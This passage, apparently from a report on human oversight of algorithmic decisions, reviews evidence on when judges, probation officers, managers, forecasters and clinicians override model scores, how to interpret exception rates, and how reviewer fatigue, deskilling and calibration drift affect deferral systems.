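Angelova and colleagues compare judges with algorithms at a fixed release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues take the tool's recommendations as they stand. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge required it.

A stricter tool can make more errors even if it ranks people as well as the judge does. Suppose the judge and the tool rank 100 arrestees identically, and 25 of them would commit a new crime if released. The riskiest 25 arrestees include ten of these future offenders, and the next 12 include four more.

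| | Cash bail required | Needless cash bail | Released and offends | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool | 37 | 23 | 11 | 34 |

The tool makes four more errors only because its cut-off is stricter. With the judge's cut-off, it would make the same decisions as the judge. Dane County's tool may similarly have ranked people well but used a cut-off that was too strict. If so, the county should first change the cut-off. The comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues is still the right one for a county that plans to adopt the tool's recommendations unchanged.

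The two sets of judges may also have differed in skill. The Dane County analysis does not report results for each judge, so a few skilled judges could account for its findings. The trial's results are also provisional, because they cover only about 40% of the cases it enrolled. But they do not depend on extrapolating beyond the data, whereas those of Angelova and colleagues do.

Judges also follow or ignore scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Judges may have felt safer because they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie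 and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. Override rates can therefore fall because judges are more worried about blame, even if the algorithm has not improved.

### Overrides in probation

US federal probation officers score each person under supervision from 0 to 18 points, using 15 factors such as criminal history and employment. The total puts the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely the officer supervises them. An officer can assign a different level if a senior officer approves.

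*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of these overrides raised it. The study measures prediction with the AUC, the chance that a person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a person without one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table covers only people with overrides and counts new arrests within two years.

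| Reason for override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Much of the fall came from a policy, not from officers' judgments about individuals. The policy let officers put people convicted of sex offences at the highest level regardless of their score, and 93% of people with this type of override ended up there, so the level did little to distinguish between them. The policy's supporters could object that the study counts every new arrest equally, when the policy was meant to prevent rare but very serious crimes. The federal system has since told officers to investigate a person's background before assigning a level.

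The discretionary overrides are a better test of human judgment, and they also made prediction worse. Officers raised about 5,100 people from the lowest level to the next one up. About 7.6% of them had a new arrest, almost the same as the 7.4% for everyone who started at the lowest level and had a discretionary override. Among people who started one level higher, 20.6% did. The officers therefore did not identify people who were unusually likely to have a new arrest.

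More than half of the reasons officers gave for overrides, such as drug problems or criminal history, were already part of the score. This is the same double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. Other reasons concerned workload. For example, a person with an electronic tag takes more of an officer's time but isn't necessarily more dangerous.

Officers rarely lowered anyone's risk level. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten) reports that, in an earlier sample of 58,524 people, officers raised 12.5% of the lowest-risk classifications but lowered only 0.2% of the highest. An officer who lowers someone's level may be blamed if that person commits a crime, but few people will notice if an officer supervises someone too closely.

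The Canadian studies that Cohen and colleagues review found similar effects. In a study of about 26,000 adults, officers overrode 16.5% of risk levels, mostly by raising them, and predictions became less accurate on every measure of reoffending. In a study of 388 young people, every override raised the risk level, and predictions again became less accurate. In a third study, officers lowered 144 levels and raised 93, but predictions still became less accurate, so excessive caution cannot be the whole explanation. In Ohio, officers overrode 7% of the risk levels for 11,008 young people. Predictions became slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

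### When supervision changes the outcome

These studies share a weakness. An officer who raises a person's risk level also supervises them more closely, which may prevent the crime the officer expected. Suppose an officer correctly overrides the low scores of 100 people, 20 of whom would be arrested again under light supervision. If closer supervision reduces that number to eight, the records show an ordinary low-risk group, and the correct overrides look like mistakes.

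Cohen and colleagues reply that 15.0% of people with overrides had a new arrest, whether they are grouped by original or adjusted level. The total is the same because both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests, so it is not evidence about the effect of supervision.

A better reply is that one step up in supervision would need to have had a very large effect. If the people whom officers raised from the lowest level had been as risky as those one level higher, closer supervision would have had to cut new arrests from about 20% to 7.6%. Supervision can also increase arrests by exposing offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, in which case the officers' choices were even worse than they look. Supervision could therefore bias the result in either direction, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

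A parole board's decisions can affect reoffending in a way that completely hides the board's good judgment. In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko found that in Georgia, more time in prison made people less likely to reoffend, and that the parole board kept riskier prisoners in for longer. If a board holds each prisoner until the risk of reoffending has fallen to 20%, all groups of prisoners will reoffend at the same rate after release. Anyone who compared the board's decisions with those outcomes would conclude that it could not tell dangerous prisoners from safe ones, even though it had judged each of them correctly.

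Kuziemko could separate the board's judgment from the effect of prison because some prisoners left at times the board had not chosen. In 1981, for example, Georgia released many prisoners early because its prisons were overcrowded. A probation service could create similar evidence by blocking a random sample of its officers' one-step overrides, so that those people stayed at their original level. If the officers were right, this group would have more new arrests than people with similar scores whom no officer had wanted to move. This would add some risk, so the service might exclude people with a history of violence.

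### Child protection

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a predictive tool has given them a score for each report, from 1 to 20, that estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home later. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool incorrect data about some families, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

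Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know the correct score, so they must have relied on other information, such as the caller's account and the family's records.

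These staff had an advantage over the probation officers because they knew what the caller had alleged, which may be the most important fact in the case. Their score relied on government records about the family and left the allegation out, whereas probation officers mostly cited facts that their score already included. The staff could also read records that might conflict with a faulty score. They might not notice a subtler fault, such as a score that slightly underestimates the risk to every infant.

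In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%, but staff reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool left out.

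A smaller gap does not show whether staff chose the right children to investigate, so it is not automatically an improvement. The evidence on accuracy was less clear and depended on how the researchers measured it. Outcomes such as removal from home are also a poor test, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills dealt with this last problem in *Better Together?*, a field experiment in a Colorado county. They randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see an algorithm's score, then checked which children were later injured using hospital records, which can include an injury whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Children had fewer injuries when workers had the score. The improvement does not seem to have come from workers following the score more closely, and Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let them concentrate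 on other details of the report. The experiment shows that workers did better with the score than without it, but not whether each departure from the score was right.

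## What a rising exception rate shows

Any agency can count how often its reviewers depart from a model's score, but few can find out whether each departure was right. If the count rises, reviewers may have become careless with a good model, or they may be correcting a model that has got worse, and the agency can't tell which from the count alone.

### Managers who hire against a test

The most detailed evidence comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

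The firms wanted workers who stayed. The median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. People hired after a workplace adopted the test stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires a yellow applicant and leaves a green one unhired, or hires a red applicant and leaves a yellow or green one unhired. They divide the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made:

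exception rate = [*Y*ₕ × *G*ᵤ + *R*ₕ × (*G*ᵤ + *Y*ᵤ)] / maximum.

*G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, with *h* for hired and *u* for unhired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow passes over four greens, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, from hiring both reds, so the exception rate is 25%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

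### Why the rate cannot separate bias from knowledge

In the model, a manager values each applicant at (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*. The term *a* is what the applicant is worth to the firm, and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The weight *k*, from 0 to 1, measures bias. The manager sees *b* exactly and *a* only roughly, and hires the applicants with the highest expected value.

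Green applicants are worth more on average, but some yellow ones will look better to the manager. How often this happens depends on the average gap between the colours, relative to how widely the manager's valuations vary within a colour. With a little algebra, that ratio becomes

(μ_G − μ_Y) / √(σ² + [*k*/(1 − *k*)]² × σ_b²).

The numerator is the difference in average worth between green and yellow applicants. σ² measures how much the manager's private information moves her estimates of *a*, and σ_b² measures how much *b* varies. The smaller the ratio, the more exceptions she makes. Better information lowers the ratio by raising σ², and more bias lowers it by raising *k*. A high exception rate can therefore come from a manager who knows a lot or from one who is badly biased.

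The quality of the hires helps to show whether a manager makes exceptions because of bias or better information. In the model, bias always makes hires worse, and better information makes an unbiased manager's hires better. If one manager makes more exceptions than another and gets worse hires, she must be biased or mistaken, although she may also have useful information. An unbiased manager would make more exceptions only if she were better informed, and then her hires would be better.

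Hoffman and colleagues found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, hires stayed for 7% less time. The figure was 6% after further adjusting for the local labour market and the mix of applicants. Workplaces with more exceptions also gained less from the test. It lengthened stays by about 26% at the average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a rate one standard deviation higher.

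### What the hiring result assumes

The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that exception rates reflect managers' choices. The data record hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks the same as one who ignored them. The second is that applicants with the same colour are equally good whichever manager they go to. A manager with unusually weak green applicants would be right to prefer yellow ones, and her hires might still leave early.

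Several checks support the assumptions. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager was less likely to run out of greens. Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job a month or more later, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare them with the people hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this could be chance. Those passed over for reds stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds. Managers were not accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity either, because exceptions did not clearly raise output per hour in the six firms that measured it.

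But the study compares managers with one another, mostly within the same workplace, where they use the same test to fill similar jobs. It does not follow one exception rate over time, and the test, the jobs and the applicants can all change from year to year. A firm whose exception rate has doubled therefore can't conclude from this study that its managers have become more biased. The managers in the study also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

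### Sales forecasts

Companies that forecast sales have kept better records of exceptions than most, because they eventually learn how much they sold. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large changes helped more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and lowering a forecast helped more often than raising it.

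*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same companies, suggests why. Forecasters need nerve to make a large change, so they usually have a good reason for it, such as a planned promotion that isn't in the computer's data. They seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they were doing something. Staff in the three companies reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, but more than a third of their upward changes went in the wrong direction. If the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

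Exceptions at the fourth company, a retailer, were easy to misjudge. Its staff's upward changes seemed to double the error, from 32% to 65%, but the staff were often estimating how much stock the company needed so that it would almost never run out, which is more than it expects to sell. An analyst has to know what reviewers were trying to estimate before scoring their exceptions.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments to the computer's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. There was little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the computer lacked.

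### Merchants and shop stock

Two field experiments with car-parts retailers measured profits directly, because better forecasts do not always raise them. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that letting merchants adjust the sales forecast that went into a stock-control algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

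The difference may come from what the merchants could change. In the later experiment they supplied a fact about demand and the algorithm still calculated the stock, much as Meehl wanted clinicians to supply observations for a formula to combine. In both experiments, merchants helped most with products whose sales were still growing. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce but could make forecasts worse when under pressure from others in the business.

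The exception rate reveals little about whether the exceptions raise profits, as the web appendix to the 2025 experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, shows. Merchants changed the forecast for 82% of established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. The changes clearly raised profits on the high-margin products but made no clear difference on the low-margin ones. About two thirds of the total benefit came from the tenth of products that earned the most.

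Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment reduces a forecast's random error. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change. The variance of the error afterwards is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The change adds variance, var(η), so it helps only if it cancels more variance in the algorithm's error than it adds, which requires cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η). In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and cancelled 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. A merchant with real but weak private information could add more variance than they cancel and make forecasts worse.

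### Drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

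One of the studies in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, has three kinds of alert with nearly the same override rate:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

The last column suggests that a hospital should cut back the allergy alerts, which doctors nearly always had good reason to ignore, and find out why doctors ignore warnings about kidneys. With only the middle column, it would treat these alerts alike. Ignoring an alert counts as appropriate here if the doctor's reason agreed with published guidelines, whether or not the patient came to harm.

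Some very high exception rates come mostly from bad alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One pairing of two types of blood thinner caused half of the alerts. Fixing that rule would help more than telling doctors to take alerts seriously.

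A high personal rate doesn't prove that a doctor is careless either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode interaction alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The study didn't sample other prescribers, so it can't show whether the frequent overriders had better or worse judgment than their colleagues.

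### One rate, two conclusions

Suppose a model decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases a month, and reviewers override 50 of its decisions. If 35 of the overrides are right and 15 are wrong, the reviewers add a net 20 correct decisions.

The next year they override 120 decisions a month, which raises the exception rate from 5% to 12%. This could turn out in two ways.

| | Exceptions | Right | Wrong | Net correct decisions |
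|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| After, if 54 are right | 120 | 54 | 66 | −12 |
| The 70 added exceptions | 70 | 19 | 51 | −32 |
| After, if 84 are right | 120 | 84 | 36 | +48 |
| The 70 added exceptions | 70 | 49 | 21 | +28 |

If 54 of the overrides are right, the office would do better with no overrides at all, and better still if it could return to the original 50. The added overrides leave it with 32 fewer correct decisions a month. If 84 are right, the reviewers are more useful than before, and the model is making at least 84 errors a month that people know how to correct. The office should then repair the model, and limiting overrides would do harm.

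Overrides can look worthwhile as a group even when the added ones reduce the number of correct decisions. If 65 of the 120 were right, the overrides would still add 10 correct decisions. But only 30 of the 70 added exceptions would be right, so the increase would have halved the benefit.

The analysis so far treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. Suppose instead that refusing a valid claim does five times as much harm as paying an invalid one, and that all 70 added exceptions turn refusals into payments. The overrides then reduce total harm if more than one in six is right. With 19 right and 51 wrong, they prevent 95 units of harm and cause 51, so even the bad outcome in the table is a net improvement.

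### What can raise the rate

At least five things can raise an exception rate, and each tends to leave a different trace.

| Cause | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| New kinds of case | The increase comes from types of case that used to be rare, while the rate within each familiar type stays the same |
| A decaying model | The model's accuracy falls on randomly chosen cases of familiar types, and most reviewers make more exceptions |
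| Looser human standards | The model's accuracy holds steady, but reviewers make more exceptions when they see the same old cases again |
| Incentives | The increase starts when pay, blame or workload changes, and mostly runs in the direction that protects or suits the reviewer |
| A threshold change | Deferrals jump on the day of the change, and the additional cases all score between the old threshold and the new one |

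The last cause raises deferrals, so an office that adds deferrals and overrides together may mistake the effect of its own decision for a change in how its staff behave. Incentives often show in the direction of overrides, as with the federal probation officers whose overrides nearly always raised people's risk levels. Workload can matter as much as blame. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of automated medicine cabinets, lists queues, unclear rules and poor training among the reasons nurses bypass the pharmacist's check.

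Settings can also explain differences between organisations. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) finds that alert and override rates differed greatly between hospitals whose staff used the pumps' safety limits about equally often, probably because the hospitals had set the limits differently.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how investigators at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, traced one increase to its source. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff in the first half of 2023 and found that eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were stable and three were rising sharply, including one that warned when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection.

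Overrides of that alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no change to the software, but the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time. The site also had many new nurses, who thought that checking isolation rules was somebody else's job. The alert had originally served infection-control administrators, and Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it only to them.

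The number of overrides rose, but the rate may hardly have changed. Staff overrode the three alerts with rising override counts 95.3% of the time and the eight with stable counts 95.0% of the time, so the most likely explanation is that the first three appeared more often. An office should track the share of alerts overridden as well as the total number of overrides.

### Tests that settle the question

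The most useful test is for the office to audit random samples of both the exceptions and the cases where the model's decision stood. The auditors should establish the right answer for each case without seeing what the model or the reviewer decided. If the outcome is unknown because of selective labels, someone has to investigate the case.

In the example, auditing the exceptions shows whether 54 or 84 of them are right. If 84 are right, the office still doesn't know whether the model has decayed or the reviewers have become better at spotting errors that were always there. Suppose the model used to make 100 errors a month, of which reviewers caught 35. The 880 cases nobody overrode would now contain 16 errors if the model still makes 100, and 156 if it makes 240. A random sample of 200 of those 880 cases would therefore contain about four errors if the model is unchanged and about 35 if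 it has decayed.

The office should also score the marginal exceptions, those that reviewers would not have made under the old standard. It can't identify which 70 of the 120 exceptions are new. But if it scored its exceptions before the increase and the cases have stayed similar, it can subtract the earlier results from the current ones to get the record of those 70, as in the table. Otherwise, it can look at the exceptions that reviewers nearly didn't make, such as the smallest changes to a forecast or the ones reviewers marked as doubtful.

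Randomly assigning cases to reviewers gives a better estimate. If one group of reviewers overrides 5% of decisions and another overrides 12% on similar cases, the difference in their total correct decisions measures the net effect of the additional overrides. That difference also reflects any difference in skill between the groups, so the office would want several reviewers in each.

A control chart, which factories use to detect faults in production, shows when a change is too large to be chance. With a normal rate *p* and *n* cases a month, the usual limits are

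*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a 5% exception rate on 1,000 cases a month, the control limits are about 2.9% and 7.1%, so a rise to 12% needs an explanation but a rise to 6% does not.

Separate charts for each reviewer and each type of case then help locate the cause. Suppose ten reviewers take 100 cases each and used to override five apiece. If all ten now override 12, something they share has probably changed, such as the model or the cases. If nine still override five and the tenth overrides 75, the total is also 120, but the office needs to talk only to the tenth reviewer. Each reviewer's chart has wider limits than the combined chart, with an upper limit of about 11.5%, because a rate based on only 100 cases varies more by chance.

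A steady overall rate can also hide large differences between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracks an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode between 34% and 40% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. Emergency departments overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%, so the overall rate would rise if a larger share of the alerts went to rheumatologists, even if every clinician behaved as before.

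In the same records, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of the others. Evidently they were relying on past use, which the alert gave too little weight. If an audit showed that these patients were safe, the developers could add past use to the rule and remove most of the exceptions. If it showed that they were not, the hospital would know to correct clinicians' habit of overriding these alerts.

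### When the rate falls or stays near zero

A falling rate is a good sign if the model has improved or its developers have added the facts that reviewers used to supply, but the rate also falls when reviewers stop checking. In the example, suppose overrides drop from 50 to ten, of which nine are right. The net benefit falls from 20 correct decisions to eight, even though the share of correct overrides rises from 70% to 90%. If the model still makes 100 errors, 91 of them now get through instead of 65.

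Sometimes a low rate mainly reflects a lack of time. Staff at the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's article adjusted only about 8% of their forecasts, while staff at a food manufacturer adjusted 91%. But the retailer had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so each still adjusted about 500 a week. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts and let the later ones pass as they tire. Fear of blame can also lower the rate, as it may have among the bail judges facing re-election.

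Inattention can lower or raise the exception rate, depending on which response takes less effort. If the model's decision stands unless someone objects, tired reviewers let it stand and the rate falls towards zero. The same concern arises when people approve nearly everything an AI agent proposes. But the rate climbs when doctors have to dismiss an alert to carry on working, because tired doctors dismiss it. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit and cause doctors to miss important alerts.

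An office can test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing old cases that the model got wrong into their normal queue. Since these cases are already closed, a mistake harms nobody. If reviewers used to catch 35 of every 100 of these errors and now catch 9, they have stopped checking carefully. If they still catch 35 but override fewer live cases, the model is probably making fewer mistakes.

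## How the boundary drifts and is gamed after deployment

An office sets its boundary using records of how well the model and the reviewers did in the past. After launch, reviewers tire, cases change and queues build up, so a boundary that was right at first can become wrong even if no one changes it. People also learn where the boundary is, and some of them benefit from getting a case across it.

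### Tired reviewers

A reviewer's accuracy can change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists' specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, which means they would wrongly recall about 17 of every 100 healthy women early and 28 late. Unless the organisers assigned reading times at random, part of the gap may reflect differences between the radiologists who read early and those who read late.

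A model with a constant specificity of 77% would have a higher false-positive rate than these radiologists at the start of the morning and a lower one by the end. If both were equally good at finding cancers, then with the best boundary the radiologists would read more scans early on and fewer later.

Few people tire enough on short tasks for their accuracy to fall sharply. Among the people who labelled CIFAR-10H, Mou and colleagues found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Each person labelled only about 200 images, though, which is much less than a day's work.

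Mou and colleagues give the rejector access to the reviewer's recent record. They use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, and train it with a version of the softmax loss. For each new case, the network also takes as input whether the reviewer was right on the last deferred case with a known answer. They tested it on simulated reviewers whose accuracy varied over 50 images as it did for three real CIFAR-10H annotators.

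| Reviewer modelled on | Ordinary deferral | Deferral using the recent record | The same, but never told whether the reviewer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The system in the last column still uses information about how the reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session, and this accounts for most of the gain. An office could probably get much of the same benefit by scheduling fewer cases for reviewers late in the day. Feedback helps more when a reviewer has an unusually bad day. When the first simulated reviewer's accuracy dropped by an unexpected 15 points, feedback added 0.58 points to the system's accuracy.

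Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, start from a fatigue curve instead. The reviewer warms up over the first few cases, and accuracy then falls with the number of cases reviewed, *n*:

accuracy = *b* + (*p* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *n*₀))).

*p* is the reviewer's peak accuracy, *b* is the accuracy of an exhausted reviewer, *n*₀ is the point halfway through the decline and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of the example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy is about 95% after 50 reviews, 73% after 100 and 51% after 150.

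FALCON keeps count of the reviewer's cases and learns by trial and error when to defer to the reviewer within a set limit on reviews. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it was 74.0% accurate on 100 classes of everyday images, compared with 71.0% for the best method that ignores fatigue. On three other image collections, it gained between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The advantage was larger with reviewers who tired quickly than with those who hardly tired.

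The two methods make different assumptions about why reviewers become less accurate. In Mou's simulations, accuracy depends on how far into the session the reviewer is, even if the model has decided most of the cases. In Zhang's, it depends only on how many cases the reviewer has decided, so each deferral makes later ones less useful. Suppose each review makes an officer 0.2 percentage points less accurate for the rest of the day. Deferring a case with 50 reviews still to come then means 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 fewer correct decisions later. The case is worth deferring only if the officer is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the model to decide it correctly. If accuracy depended only on the time of day, giving the officer fewer cases in the morning would not improve decisions in the afternoon.

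Both sets of results depend heavily on simulated reviewers. Zhang's simulated reviewer is as likely to get an easy case wrong as a hard one, gets equally tired from every case and doesn't recover during a session. Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' real answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last of which could be due to chance. In a separate test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the reviewer's fatigue to make the methods differ more, so the results don't indicate how much a hospital would gain.

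Mou and colleagues warn that tracking fatigue could also harm staff, because an employer could use records of each reviewer's recent mistakes to monitor individuals.

### Loss of skill

People can lose skills they stop practising, and rest doesn't restore them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a model to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the model before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

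The study had no comparison group of centres that never used the model, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Still, a fall of six points within months is large enough to justify checking for the same effect elsewhere.

The Polish doctors received advice from the model during examinations, whereas reviewers in a deferral system still decide cases by themselves. The risk for these reviewers is that they see a narrower range of cases. A radiologist who reads only suspicious scans might gradually lose a sense of what normal variation looks like.

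One defence is to give reviewers some of the cases that the model would normally decide. A benefit office whose model decides 9,000 claims could send 5% of them to reviewers, which would take about 112 hours at fifteen minutes each. If it chose the claims at random, it could use the same reviews to audit the model.

### Changing cases and a fixed threshold

A model's stated confidence can become wrong when the world changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a month and sends human reviewers any claim on which its model is less than 80% confident. The 300 claims below that threshold all come from self-employed people, and the model is 75% confident and 75% accurate on them. Reviewers are 85% accurate on every type of claim, so they get 30 more of these claims right each month than the model would.

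Then a new tenancy law makes the model much less accurate on 200 housing claims. Its confidence on them is still 90%, but its accuracy falls to 60%. The office continues to defer the self-employment claims, although review improves accuracy by 25 points on housing claims and only 10 points on self-employment claims. If reviewers took all the housing claims and 100 of the self-employment claims, the same amount of work would add 60 correct decisions instead of 30. The deferral rate is 30% before and after the law changes, so the office can't detect the problem by monitoring that rate.

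In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues trained several models on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on later patients over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration worsened, and they increasingly overstated the risk. A hospital that referred every patient whose predicted risk exceeded a fixed threshold would therefore have referred more and more patients who didn't need it.

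A deferral policy can perform far worse when it trusts a poorly calibrated model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has language models answer each question 20 times and measures their confidence by the share of answers that match. On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. When fewer matched, its accuracy hardly varied with the amount of agreement. A deferral policy that took the agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best policy that learned from experts' answers. Regret measures how much worse a policy does than one that knows the model's true accuracy at every level of confidence. On maths questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the gap between the two policies was usually much smaller.

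An office can recalibrate its model by adjusting the stated probabilities to match recent outcomes. But recalibrating for the housing claims in the example would require outcomes from cases the model decided, and an office that learns outcomes only from the cases it reviews doesn't have them.

### Errors that no reviewer sees

As in the earlier council tenancy example, a system that learns only from deferred cases can wrongly stop deferring one type of case after a few favourable reviews, and it then receives no data that would correct the mistake.

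*To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows how much this depends on luck. One policy deferred according to the model's average accuracy in the reviews so far. In 100 runs on the same maths questions with a small language model, the share of questions it deferred ranged from 15% to 31%, and its regret from 11 to 10,658. On all nine combinations of model and question set, the runs that deferred less tended to have more regret.

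The proposed remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews. After three correct answers out of three, the simple average is 100%, but the pessimistic estimate, using the formula for a run of 100,000 questions, is only about 1%. It takes about 40 correct answers in a row to raise that estimate to 70%. The system therefore keeps requesting reviews until it has good evidence that it can do without them.

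The method's pessimism leads to extra reviews and does not fully solve drift. The method assumes that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. Once it stops sending a type of case to human reviewers, it can't detect whether the model later gets worse on that type. An office whose cases change therefore needs to keep having people review a few cases of every type.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a way to do this on social networks. In one example, a system always prioritises text posts for review because people go on reading them for longer, so it never learns which videos are harmful. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts whose main value is what the system can learn from them. Reviewers take these posts first, but the queue never holds more than one, so it uses little of their time. Lykouris and Weng prefer this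 to setting aside a fixed group of reviewers for labelling, because the group would keep labelling even when the main queue was overloaded.

### Queues

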